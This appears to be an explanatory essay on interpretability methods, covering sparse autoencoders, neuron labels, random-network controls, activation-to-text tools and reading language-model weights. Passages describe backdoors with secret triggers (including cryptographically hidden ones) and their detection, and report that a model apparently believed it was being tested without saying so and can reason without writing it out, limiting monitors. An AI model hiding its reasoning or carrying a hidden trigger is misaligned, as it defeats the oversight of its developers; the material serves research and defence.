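Suppose a layer has two neurons and the decoder has learned three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder takes the dot product of x with each direction, and k is 1, so only the latent with the largest product stays active. For x = (3, 0), the products are 3, 0 and 1.8, so the first latent stays active and the reconstruction is 3 × (1, 0) = (3, 0). For x = (1.2, 1.6), the products are 1.2, 1.6 and 2, so the third latent stays active and the reconstruction is 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). The first neuron is active on both inputs, so its top examples would mix two kinds of text. The first and third latents are each active on only one input, and the second is active on neither.

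Real SAEs are far larger. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) used 64 latents per residual stream dimension and kept 32 latents active at a time. For a model as wide as GPT-2 small, this gives 49,152 latents per layer. That is too many to label by hand, so *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* offers an open-source pipeline in which language models write the explanations and help score them.

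A transcoder has the same structure as an SAE, but it is trained to predict an MLP layer's output from that layer's input, rather than to reproduce the vector it receives. It also does this through a few active latents. Because a transcoder approximates a step of the network's computation, while an SAE describes a state, it is more useful for tracing how one feature leads to another.

Researchers turned to these auxiliary networks because individual neurons seemed too hard to read, but several groups questioned that in 2026. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAE latents, and they traced circuits using only neurons. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) also found that neurons are sparse, predictable and easy to describe concisely. Cammarata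 estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of neurons have one main function, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately.

In 2023, Cammarata had interpreted only 1.7% of the neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. thezvi warns in *I Can See Everything* that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. A fairer comparison is within GPT-2 XL, where Cammarata now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons. That figure still depends on how many weak activations are counted and how broad "one meaning" can be. Whether neurons or latents prove to be the better unit, they are usually named after the inputs that activate them, so the problems below affect both.

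### Inputs that nobody sampled

Suppose a model misbehaves on one input in a million. A sample of 100,000 independent random inputs then has only about a 9.5% chance of including one that triggers the misbehaviour (1 − 0.999999^100,000 ≈ 0.095). Raising that chance to 95% would take about three million inputs. But if users send the model a hundred million prompts a day, it will misbehave on about a hundred of them.

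A model may still have a behaviour that doesn't appear in a large sample. A behaviour that occurs on 3 in 100,000 inputs has a 5% chance of being absent from a sample of 100,000. This calculation also assumes that the sample resembles the inputs the model will receive in use. If someone has trained the model to misbehave when it reads a secret password, ordinary text may never contain that password, however large the sample.

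An atlas has no cell for something absent from the photographs used to build it, and nothing in training leads an SAE to learn a latent for something absent from its data. Neel Nanda, an AI researcher at Google DeepMind, worries that a complete picture of what a neuron does will be hard to guarantee, according to Hindustan Times. A neuron with a harmless meaning might contribute to something harmful when it is active together with another. The neurons in a single layer of GPT-2 small form about 4.7 million pairs, many of which may never be strongly active together in a given sample.

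Tests of a model's behaviour have the same problem. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that nobody can test a model in every possible environment, so the company relies on tests in more limited settings. It also uses AI agents to search for inputs that cause misbehaviour. Such a search can find rare triggers much faster than random sampling, but a failed search doesn't prove that there are none.

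### Labels that change with the dataset

Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) found that the same neuron in BERT could seem to mean different things on different collections of text. This could happen if, for example, a neuron responded to lists of names. Its top examples would be team sheets in a collection of sports reports and lists of defendants in a collection of court records. Each set of examples would suggest a plausible label, and nothing in the set would show that the label was too narrow.

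The data determines both which latents an SAE learns and which examples a researcher sees. SAEs trained on different datasets find quite different latents in the same model. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a commentator's account of the field, attributes part of the disappointment of 2024 and 2025 to such disagreements between teams. The labels researchers gave features also turned out to be too neat. A feature named "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to God.

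Looking at what a neuron does once it is active can reduce the dependence on the dataset. An MLP neuron adds a multiple of a fixed weight vector to the residual stream, and that vector is the same for every dataset. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B that adds "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Someone who looked only at the inputs would probably have called it polysemantic, and an automated description of when it is active did not mention "John". In the cases the paper sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

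*SAEVerbalizer* (2026) takes a similar approach to latents. A language model explains a latent from its decoder direction alone, without seeing any texts on which the latent is active, so the explanation can't depend on a poor choice of examples. The direction still comes from an SAE trained on some dataset, though. Knowing what a neuron or latent writes also isn't enough to determine when it will be active. Adding the vector for "John" could improve a chatbot's reply in one conversation and worsen it in another.

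### Structure of the data and structure of the model

More varied data would make labels more reliable and leave fewer gaps, but it would not address an objection that interpretability researchers debated in early 2025. They distinguished features of the activations, which help describe the vectors at one layer, from features of the model, which its later computations use. They claimed that methods like SAEs, when applied to one layer in isolation, are likely to find features of the activations.

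The argument's starting premise is that activations contain structure the model doesn't use. Suppose a network receives two numbers that always lie on a complicated curve because of how the data was generated, but the network treats them as unrelated. Its activations will still trace a version of the curve, and a researcher who plots them may mistake this property of the data for something the network has learned.

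The next premise is that a method trained only to reconstruct activations will learn the sparsest description of them. Suppose a layer represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and later layers use colour and shape separately. An SAE with four latents could learn "blue", "red", "square" and "circle", but then two latents would be active for each object. It will instead learn one latent for each combination, because then only one has to be active. The earlier example with two neurons has the same ambiguity. The vector (1.2, 1.6) equals both 2 × (0.6, 0.8) and 1.2 × (1, 0) + 1.6 × (0, 1). The SAE produced the first decomposition only because it was limited to one active latent.

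Something similar happens in GPT-2 small. The vectors that enter its first layer include a code for each token's position, and these codes lie on a curve. An SAE trained on these vectors divides the curve into small segments, with a latent for each. The segments describe the curve well, but later layers may not divide it in the same places.

The last premise is that the missing information lies in how later layers use the activations. Suppose one combination of ten ReLU neurons' activations approximates x², and the next weight matrix uses only that combination. The activations alone don't distinguish it from the other directions in the ten-dimensional space. The weight matrix makes the right direction obvious in such a small network. But a real layer may compute thousands of functions at once with overlapping groups of neurons. Many directions that no later layer uses could then still appear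 meaningful when we look at the inputs that activate them most.

If all three premises hold, reconstructing activations well doesn't guarantee finding the parts that the model computes with. Researchers have given several replies.

- **Test the features by changing them.** If strengthening a latent changes the model's behaviour as its label predicts, the model probably uses something like it. OpenAI did this with SAE latents that contributed more to misaligned answers than to aligned ones. Many were close to words such as "outrage" and "fraudulent", and the researchers then strengthened or suppressed latents individually to check for a causal link. Defenders of the objection answered that a direction merely close to one the model uses would also have an effect, and that it is often unclear what the ideal effect would be.
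- **The exact units may not matter.** Knowing that a model represents "red" and "square" is valuable even if the SAE has a single latent for "red square". The answer to this was that the raw neuron activations already contain all the information, so finding the right units is the whole purpose of the exercise.
- **Use more of the network.** Transcoders, for instance, have to account for what a layer does with its input. Defenders of the objection agreed that this was a step in the right direction, but noted that it doesn't solve every case. If a layer merely rotates vectors that lie on a curve, a transcoder can still cut the curve into segments that the model never uses.

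The researchers who raised the objection conceded that it was not conclusive. Most of their cases are thought experiments, which show that the two kinds of feature can differ but not how often they do in large models. Later evidence suggests that connections are worth checking. One note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's downstream connections predict whether it will steer the model's behaviour, as one would expect if activity alone doesn't determine a feature's importance.

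### Scores without a control

Researchers often judge an SAE by how well a language model can explain its latents. In one test, known as fuzzing, a language model first writes an explanation from texts on which a latent is active. It then receives texts with certain words marked and uses the explanation to decide whether those words activate the latent. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

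To test whether high scores show that an SAE has found something the model learned, Heap and colleagues also trained SAEs on transformers with wholly or partly random weights. They used Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals. In another, they kept the trained embeddings and randomized the rest. They also tested the models before any training.

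In the largest model Heap and colleagues tested, the fuzzing scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while in the smallest models the randomized versions scored noticeably lower. They also replaced each token's embedding in the trained model with fresh random noise, so that the same word had a different vector every time. This control brought the scores down to near chance, which shows that the test can detect a lack of structure, though it often can't distinguish a trained network from a randomized one.

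A likely reason is that a random network still preserves much of the structure of its input. The word "the" starts from the same vector wherever it occurs, so a latent can learn to respond to it. Such a latent is easy to explain and scores highly, although the network contributed nothing interesting. To check this, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity spread across different tokens. In trained models the spread increased from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In randomized models it was generally lower and did not increase with depth.

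Trained and random networks therefore differ, but the usual scores can miss the difference. In the January 2026 revision of their paper, Heap and colleagues call these scores "useful but insufficient proxies" and recommend routinely comparing trained networks with random ones and directly measuring how abstract a latent is. They acknowledge that some latents in trained models clearly reflect learned computation. Their results also don't extend to all kinds of data, since earlier work on chess games found that SAEs extract much more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones.

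### Translating activations into text

Despite these problems, activations connect a network to the data that matter, which weights alone can't do. Someone could know every weight of a classifier that separates A from B and still, without knowing what A and B are, have no idea whether it is safe. Sampling is also less of a problem when monitoring a model in use, because a monitor can read the activations on each input as it arrives and doesn't have to predict what the model will do on unseen inputs.

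The newest tools turn those activations into ordinary sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool made of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation vector in place of a word's embedding and writes a description. The second, the reconstructor, estimates the vector from that description. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that yield accurate estimates.

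This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore start by training both models on summaries of the text that preceded each activation, and penalize the verbalizer for drifting too far from ordinary language. They measure success by the share of activation variance that the reconstruction explains. Always guessing the average activation would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The score is 0.3 to 0.4 after the initial training on summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 after the full procedure.

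Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that it was fixated on the user's first language being Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. The researchers also tested a description by editing it. At the end of the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the description mentioned "rabbit" as the planned rhyme. They changed the words about rabbits to words about mice, converted the difference between the two descriptions into a vector and added it to the model's activations. About half the time, the model then wrote a line that fitted the new plan, often ending in "mouse" or "house".

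The tool can also reveal suspicions that a model doesn't express. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of May and June* reports that on 10 of 16 evaluations, the tool's descriptions indicated more than 5% of the time that Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned the possibility. The rate for ordinary conversations was 4%, so a weak signal on any one evaluation could be noise. But the rate also changed as expected when researchers made the tests more realistic, which is better evidence that the tool measures something real.

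The main weakness is confabulation. For example, a description of a text about a historical dynasty may name a king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that such claims usually have the right theme even when the details are false, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. Two papers from October 2026 argue that the training objective is the problem. As the title of *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) suggests, a description may contain enough clues to identify an activation without explaining it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev, who independently developed a similar tool. In that experiment, descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear classifiers trained on the activations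 were better at sorting them into categories.

Anthropic uses such tools anyway, partly because reading a model's written reasoning is becoming less reliable. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so more of its thinking may be visible only in its activations. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

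## The case for studying the weights themselves

Activations cover only the inputs that somebody has run, so some researchers want to work out what a network does directly from its weights. Their argument has three premises:

1. The weights and the architecture fix a network's output on every possible input.
2. Any sample covers only a tiny fraction of those inputs.
3. Researchers can extract facts about the untested inputs from the weights.

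If all of this is true, studying the weights can reveal behaviour that no collection of activations would show. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) apply this argument to backdoors, which are behaviours that someone plants in a model to appear only when the input contains a secret trigger. They call activation-based methods reactive because, although the backdoor is always in the weights, a researcher can see its effect on activations only by running the model on an input that contains the trigger, which usually only the attacker knows.

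### Determining is not revealing

Atkinson (2024), in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, states the first premise, that the weights and architecture together completely specify a network's behaviour over all possible inputs. This is true almost by definition, but it depends on including the architecture. Without its ReLU, the neuron from the first section would output −2 on the input (1, 4) instead of 0. In a language model, the weights fix a score for each possible next token. Chatbots usually pick the token at random with probabilities based on those scores, so the weights determine how likely a reply is, but not which reply a user gets.

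Samples also cover only a tiny fraction of possible inputs. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which can form about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens. Even a large sample can miss a rare behaviour, as calculated in the previous section. However, most of those texts are gibberish, and a network that treats similar inputs alike may not behave unexpectedly on inputs outside a good sample. Untested inputs are a problem mainly when the network handles some of them differently, as it does with a trigger.

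Extracting facts from the weights is much harder. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a short program that returns "yes" if the hash of its input equals a stored value, and "no" otherwise. A hash is a scrambled version of the input that is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. The program determines which input gets a "yes", but nobody can work out what that input is by reading the program. Kabra and colleagues cite work showing that an attacker can similarly use cryptography to give a neural network a backdoor that no efficient procedure can trigger without the key.

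The third premise therefore can't hold for every network and every question, but it may still hold for ordinarily trained networks and many of the questions people ask about them.

### Many pictures of one function

Whole networks, like the attention matrices in the first section, can look very different and still compute the same function. Suppose a network passes a number x to two ReLU neurons without biases, multiplies each activation by an outgoing weight and adds the results.

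| Version | Incoming weights | Outgoing weights | Output for x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, 1 | 3, 4 | 6 + 4 = 10 |
| First neuron scaled by 10 | 20, 1 | 0.3, 4 | 6 + 4 = 10 |
| Neurons in the opposite order | 1, 2 | 4, 3 | 4 + 6 = 10 |

The three versions give the same output for every x. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights (and its bias, if it has one) by a positive number c also multiplies its activation by c, and dividing the outgoing weight by c cancels this out. But in a drawing of the incoming weights, the first neuron would look twice as important as the second in the original and twenty times as important in the scaled version.

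Real networks have far more of this freedom. The 3,072 neurons in one MLP layer of GPT-2 small can appear in any order, and the number of orders has more than 9,000 digits. Scaling doesn't work exactly in GPT-2 because its neurons use a smooth function instead of the ReLU. Attention heads allow more than reordering and scaling. If we multiply all of a head's queries by any invertible matrix and apply the matching inverse to its keys, every attention score stays the same, but the query and key matrices may look nothing like the originals.

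These symmetries are a good reason to distrust a drawing of raw weights. The argument for studying weights still holds, because the function is the same in every version and a researcher can draw quantities that also stay the same. In the example, the product of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights is always 6 for one neuron and 4 for the other. For a head, the product of the query and key matrices, such as M in the two-token example, is also unchanged. Sorting or grouping neurons by what they connect to deals with their arbitrary order. Training often helps too, since many developers penalize the sum of the squared weights. For a fixed product of 6, that sum is smallest when both weights are about 2.45, so training is unlikely to produce the version with 20 and 0.3.

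Activations have the same problem. Scaling the first neuron raises its activation for x = 1 from 2 to 20, and reordering the neurons rearranges any plot of their activations.

*A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews the field that treats trained weights as data to analyse. A central subject in this field is symmetries, which are changes to the weights that preserve what a network computes. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) sets language models 42 tasks that involve reading, repairing or building other networks. It applies symmetries by rotating and reordering each network's internal dimensions, so that the models can't rely on remembered positions of particular weights.

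### The dataset as one more layer

A different objection is that weights and inputs don't need separate kinds of analysis. *Weights & Activations*, a short web note, argues this for tensor networks, which consist of arrays of numbers multiplied together. It calls the distinction between input-based and weight-based analysis "an off-by-one error" and treats a dataset as one more linear layer that converts an example's index into a vector. Placing this layer in front of a tensor network gives another tensor network, so the same methods apply.

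The neuron with weights 2 and −1 shows how this works. Its inputs in the first section were (3, 1) and (1, 4). If we make them the columns of a matrix X, then

(2, −1) X = (2, −1) [[3, 1], [1, 4]] = (5, −2),

which are the two totals the neuron computed before its ReLU. Mathematically, this is the same operation as multiplying two weight matrices. A language model's embedding is already a layer of this kind, with tokens in place of examples. Multiplying the embedding by a neuron's incoming weights gives one number for each token in the vocabulary. We could describe the result as a product of weights or as a partial run on every token.

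Input-agnostic and input-specific analysis therefore differ in degree, but the difference in coverage still matters. The embedding contains every token that can occur, while X contains only the collected examples. According to the note itself, adding the dataset also changes the result from the similarity of pixels or words to the similarity of samples. The equivalence also depends on being able to multiply everything together, and no single matrix product describes two layers with a ReLU between them.

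The blurred boundary caused a practical problem for Marasini and colleagues, because some of their tasks forbid forward passes (runs of the network on an input). Their software enforces this rule by tracing the operations a model performs on the weights and flagging any sequence that amounts to running the network. They could not enforce it by limiting computation, because a legitimate analysis of a weight matrix often takes more arithmetic than a forward pass. Anyone who has the weights and the architecture can run the network, so "weights only" describes a method more than a limit on the available information.

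### Proofs that cover every input

Sometimes a fact about all inputs follows from the weights. In the two-token head with matrix M, a scores 2 against b and 0 against itself. Take a text of n tokens that contains at least one of each. An a gives b the smallest total share of its attention when the text has only one b, and that share is e² / (e² + n − 1). For eight tokens this is 7.39/14.39 ≈ 0.51. Each a therefore gives more than half its attention to b in all 494 texts of up to eight tokens that contain both. For nine tokens the minimum drops to 0.48, so the guarantee no longer holds.

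Gross, Agrawal and colleagues did the same for trained models in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). Their transformers had a single attention layer and learned to output the largest of a few numbers. With four numbers and 64 possible values for each, there are about 16.8 million inputs. Running the model on every input proves its exact accuracy, but each additional number multiplies the number of inputs by 64.

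A shorter proof uses knowledge of how the model works. The head attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output, so it is enough to check in the weight matrices that this number's effect outweighs the worst interference the others could cause. This guarantees a minimum accuracy without running every input. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 such proof strategies and applied them to models trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the model, and a more faithful understanding gave tighter guarantees.

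They also found that the main obstacle to extending the method is the many small irregularities in trained weight matrices that follow no pattern. A short proof has to assume the worst case for each irregularity, and the worst cases add up even if they could never all happen on one input. Compact proofs confirm the third premise in its most demanding form, a guarantee that covers every input, but only for tiny models with a task that people already understood.

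### Language models as readers

Someone writing a proof about a network needs an idea of how the network works. In November 2026, the MIT researchers Takehi, Teoh, Zhang and Khattab reported in a blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, that a general-purpose language model can get such ideas from the raw weights. In one experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received the weights of a small game-playing network as text and named the game.

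Goworek, Hickey and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute repeated this within weeks. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), they report that Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each named the game in all 12 attempts, three for each of four networks. When the team shuffled the weights within each matrix, both models fell to chance, so they had not just been guessing popular games. Smaller models are less reliable. Willison got Qwen3.8-27B to interpret such weights on a laptop, but over 132 attempts Goworek and colleagues found that it named the right game only 38% of the time, compared with 15% for shuffled weights.

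The models mostly read the first layer. Each neuron in that layer has a weight for every kind of object in every cell of the board, and the prompt labels the kinds (the player, moving objects, obstacles and so on). The weights therefore show where each kind of object matters. A person can see this too by drawing the weights as a heat map in the shape of the board. For a harder test, Goworek and colleagues designed three new games and trained networks to play them. Astra recovered the layout but mostly missed the rules, such as which action does what, and often named a familiar game that didn't fit.

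*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* separates reading from guessing more directly. Claude Opus 5.5 received image classifiers with about 125,000 weights each, but no tools or class names. Two had learned CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and Opus named the dataset with at least 90% confidence. It had noticed that the last layer's weights divide the ten outputs into two groups, vehicles and animals.

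The experimenter then moved the vehicles to other output positions, which leaves the network's accuracy unchanged. Opus found the two groups in their new positions but still named the outputs in the standard order, and all nine pairs of classes it interpreted were wrong. It also mistook a 99.57% accurate satellite image classifier for one trained on animal photographs. It correctly found that a greenish feature favoured output 4, but called that output "frog" when it was trees.

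Most of these tests ran only once, and following 125,000 weights without a calculator may be too much for any reader. Still, Opus got the structure from the weights, and it got the names from its memory of famous datasets or, for the game networks, from the prompt.

Reading the weights can reveal much more when a network has a simple design. Astra can also write a network's weights directly instead of training them, and its Breakout network has only 815 non-zero weights out of 20,486. Goworek and colleagues asked Opus 5.5 and Astra to translate this network into ordinary code. Both could analyse the weights in Python but could not run the network. The models' programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Both models also found that no connection leads from the bricks to the output, so the bricks cannot affect the network's move on any possible board. A network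 trained to play the same game in the usual way has hardly any zero weights, so a reader could not rule out a whole kind of input this way.

Language models can read weights quite well using code, even when they can't run the network. On the ten reading tasks in WeightBench, average scores ranged from 0.47 out of 1 for DeepSeek v4-flash to 0.93 for GPT-6.1-sol. The tasks include identifying what a small network was trained to do and locating attention heads that continue repeated text in transformers without their embeddings. The scores are lower bounds, because any run that the software flagged as a possible rule violation counted as zero.

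### A repair that also used runs of the model

The most widely reported result of the MIT post came from running the model as well as inspecting its weights. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, tended to repeat itself on maths problems until it reached its 32,768-token limit. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, Astra could inspect and change the weights in Python and test the model on practice questions in up to 50 rounds of forward passes. *Self-WSP* (2026), a follow-up in which a model edits itself, adds that Astra never saw the test questions.

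Astra traced the repetition to a direction that the MLPs in layers 15 and 19 add to the residual stream. It weakened that direction by changing 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total. The score on MATH-500, a standard set of maths problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, while the share of answers that reached the token limit fell from 93% to 33.1%.

The experiments gave Astra different kinds of access.

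| Task | Available besides the weights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Name the game a network plays | Labels for the inputs | Succeeded |
| Tell which of two language models is sycophantic | Python | Failed |
| The same | Python and attention patterns | Succeeded |
| Repair Qwen3.5-0.8B | Python, practice questions and forward passes | 7.9% to 48.1% |

Goworek and colleagues cite a critic who counted only three experiments in the post that used raw weights alone, none of them on a language model. The sycophancy test directly compares weights with activations and attention patterns. In that test, Astra had to find the model that flatters its users, and it needed the attention patterns to do so.

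It is hard to tell how much the Qwen repair depended on understanding the weights, since trial and error could also have produced it. *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?* (2026) replaces the language model with a fixed algorithm that edits weights using only forward passes, so a successful edit doesn't prove that a person or model understood the network. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) compares ordinary further training with edits made by language models and concludes that the editing approach "adds legibility, not accuracy". Its advantage is that a person can inspect the weights to see what the edit does.

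The same method failed on Gemma 3 270M, a model that seldom repeats itself. Its MATH-500 score rose from 6.8% to 7.7% at best. *Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей* (2026), a Russian news report, explains that Gemma's ordinary mistakes in arithmetic and algebra could not be reduced to one local fault that an edit might correct. The Qwen edit, by contrast, had removed an obstacle to abilities the model already had. Another critic found that Qwen's gain shrinks sharply when the model picks its tokens with different settings.

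When a model fails to show a skill, it would be useful to know in advance whether something is blocking the skill or the model never learned it. WeightBench includes five tasks that test for this by mixing the two cases. The three Claude models scored about as well as random guessing, and GPT-6.1-sol did worse. On the repair tasks, no language model came close to a fix found by gradient descent.

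### Searching for hidden behaviour

Studying the weights is most promising when nobody knows which inputs to try. Goel and colleagues explored this case using fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on narrower data. They wanted to take the weight difference, the new weights minus the old ones, and describe it in words.

In one study, researchers made 4,760 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-4B, each with a favourite topic that it brought up only when the prompt started with a code containing three secret digits. Using 4,660 of these versions, they trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights that can be added to any of them, to make the model answer "What topic were you trained on?" On the remaining 100 versions, the answers scored 4.76 out of 5 for similarity to the true topic. A comparison method, which asked the fine-tuned models 20 ordinary questions without the adapter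 or the code, scored 1.38. The adapter did almost as well when the trigger was an invisible character that had never appeared in the adapter's training.

This reveals something about inputs that nobody ran, since the question doesn't contain the code. But the model still has to run to answer it, and Goel and colleagues leave open whether the adapter works mainly on the weights or on the activations. The adapters also transferred poorly between tasks. A second adapter, trained to summarize news that a model had learned, scored 4.22 on that task but 1.22 on hidden topics, and the topic adapter did just as badly on news.

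Kabra and colleagues worked from the weights without running the target network on any inputs. Atkinson had asked why researchers don't simply train a model to turn weights into interpretations, and they tried this with very small transformers of about 2,000 parameters. They first taught a language model to predict a transformer's output from its weights and an input. Its accuracy in predicting the result of an MLP layer stalled at 45% because it had learned a shortcut that ignored the layer's weights. Accuracy on unseen transformers reached 99% when the language model computed only one matrix product at a time and ordinary code did the rest.

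They then trained a language model to answer questions about oddities in the weights, such as whether some neurons are never active. The training included harmless defects but no backdoors. Even so, in the test, the model's answers made a randomly chosen backdoored transformer look more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one 93% of the time for a standard attack and 81% of the time across four kinds of attack. A hand-made statistic was slightly better on one of the four kinds but worse than chance on another.

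When set to catch 94% of the standard backdoors, the detector also flagged 20% of the clean models. If one model in a hundred had a backdoor, fewer than 5% of the flagged models would be real cases. This might be good enough to choose which models to examine more closely, but not to conclude that a flagged model has a backdoor.

General-purpose models can also detect tampering. Goworek and colleagues gave weights to Astra as plain text, without letting it run code. In 10 of 10 runs, it picked out a small language model that someone had poisoned during training, and in 7 of 10 it picked out one poisoned by extra training afterward. It also identified a malicious adapter in 23 of 32 cases. But it never found a trigger or described the malicious behaviour.

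Goel and colleagues also failed to recover triggers. They trained adapters to report the secret digits instead of the topic, but all 500 answers across five models were wrong. They offer an explanation they call partly speculative: a model may be able to produce the hidden behaviour without being able to identify its trigger. Finding the trigger would require running the model's own detector backward, which may be as hard as reversing a hash.

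Size is a further barrier. Kabra and colleagues expect that feeding complete weight matrices to a language model will take too much computation beyond a few million parameters, and even GPT-2 small has more than a hundred million. The models that Astra examined and repaired are thousands of times smaller than Astra, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains*. In the same article, the Oxford researcher Fazl Barez suggests that Astra can probably do this only because its training included earlier experiments in which people read the weights.

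## Pictures of the weights in image networks

People were reading weights from drawings decades before language models could. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) trained a small network on two family trees, one English and one Italian, which had the same shape and twelve people each. The network receives a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "has aunt", and must output the right relatives. Hinton trained it on 100 of the 104 such facts in the trees. It got all four remaining facts right in one run and three in another.

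Each person has a separate input, and the 24 inputs feed six hidden neurons. Hinton drew these 144 weights as rectangles, white for positive and black for negative, with larger areas for larger weights. Each neuron has its own panel, in which the weight for each English person is directly above the weight for the matching Italian. The first neuron's weights mainly separate the English from the Italians. The second neuron's weights sort people by generation and the sixth neuron's by branch of the family, although neither appears in any of the facts. No neuron encodes the person's sex. Hinton thinks this is probably because the sex of the answer depends only on the relationship (an aunt is always a woman), and one of the neurons that receive the relationship does encode it.

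Only one person is active at a time, so each weight is that person's effect on the neuron. To make the sizes of the weights meaningful, Hinton also reduced each weight by 0.2% after every update. Over the 1,500 updates, a weight that never helped to reduce the error would shrink to about 5% of its starting value, so the weights that stay large are the useful ones. This weight decay amounts to the penalty on squared weights mentioned in the previous section. Two neurons with a weight of 2 each have a smaller penalty (a sum of squares of 8) than one neuron with a weight of 4 (16), so training sometimes splits a job between two neurons, and each looks half as important as a single neuron would.

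First-layer filters in image networks are readable for a similar reason. Each weight multiplies the red, green or blue value of one pixel, so a filter can be drawn as a small colour picture. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) shows all 96 first-layer filters of the original AlexNet. Many are stripes of a particular width and direction, and others are coloured blobs. Among image patches with the same sum of squared values, the one that matches the filter produces the largest total, so the picture also shows the filter's ideal input.

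The drawing also showed an effect of the hardware. AlexNet was too big for one graphics processor, so its designers split it between two that exchanged data only at certain layers. The filters on one processor mostly ignored colour, while those on the other mostly responded to particular colours. This happened in every training run, whatever the random starting weights.

### Why hidden layers are harder to draw

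AlexNet's second layer has 256 filters of 5 × 5 × 48 weights. The 48 is the number of channels, each of which is the output of one earlier neuron at every position in the image. A filter with 48 channels can't be shown directly as a colour image, which has only three, and nobody knows in advance what each channel represents. Researchers seldom looked at individual weights outside first layers and toy networks until a group centred on OpenAI began doing so systematically around 2020. *Visualizing Weights* describes the group's methods, mostly using InceptionV1, a Google image classifier also known as GoogLeNet.

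The methods address three difficulties. A weight has no meaning without context, like an instruction whose variables have no names. Important interactions can also link neurons several layers apart, with no single weight between them. Finally, there are too many weights to draw them all. Drawing every connection into AlexNet's second layer would take 256 × 48 = 12,288 grids, and that layer contains less than 1% of the network's 60 million parameters.

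### Reducing the channels to three

The quickest method compresses the channels until they fit into red, green and blue. It uses non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), which sorts the channels into a few groups and finds one spatial pattern for each group. Suppose a neuron has weights from four channels at three positions:

| Position | Grass | Fur | Clear sky | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2 | 1 | −3 | −1 |
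| Middle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | −2 | −1 | 3 | 1 |

NMF can reproduce this table exactly with two groups. One contains 2 parts grass and 1 part fur, with the pattern (1, 0, −1) from left to right. The other contains 3 parts clear sky and 1 part blur, with the pattern (−1, 0, 1). The neuron responds to fine texture on the left and smooth areas on the right.

An unrestricted method would need only one group, made of 2 parts grass, 1 part fur, −3 parts sky and −1 part blur. That is more compact but harder to name, because it combines opposites. NMF prevents this by requiring the amounts in each group to be zero or positive. The variant for weights is "one-sided" because the spatial patterns may still contain negative numbers, which are necessary for representing inhibition.

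With three groups, a 5 × 5 × 48 filter becomes a 5 × 5 colour image, and a researcher can look over a whole layer at once. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* had earlier applied NMF to activations, but those groups describe the network's response to one photograph and must be recomputed for each new one, while groups found in the weights stay the same. The colours show that a neuron has learned some spatial structure, but not what the structure is for, because the groups are still unlabelled.

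### Stripes in the last layer

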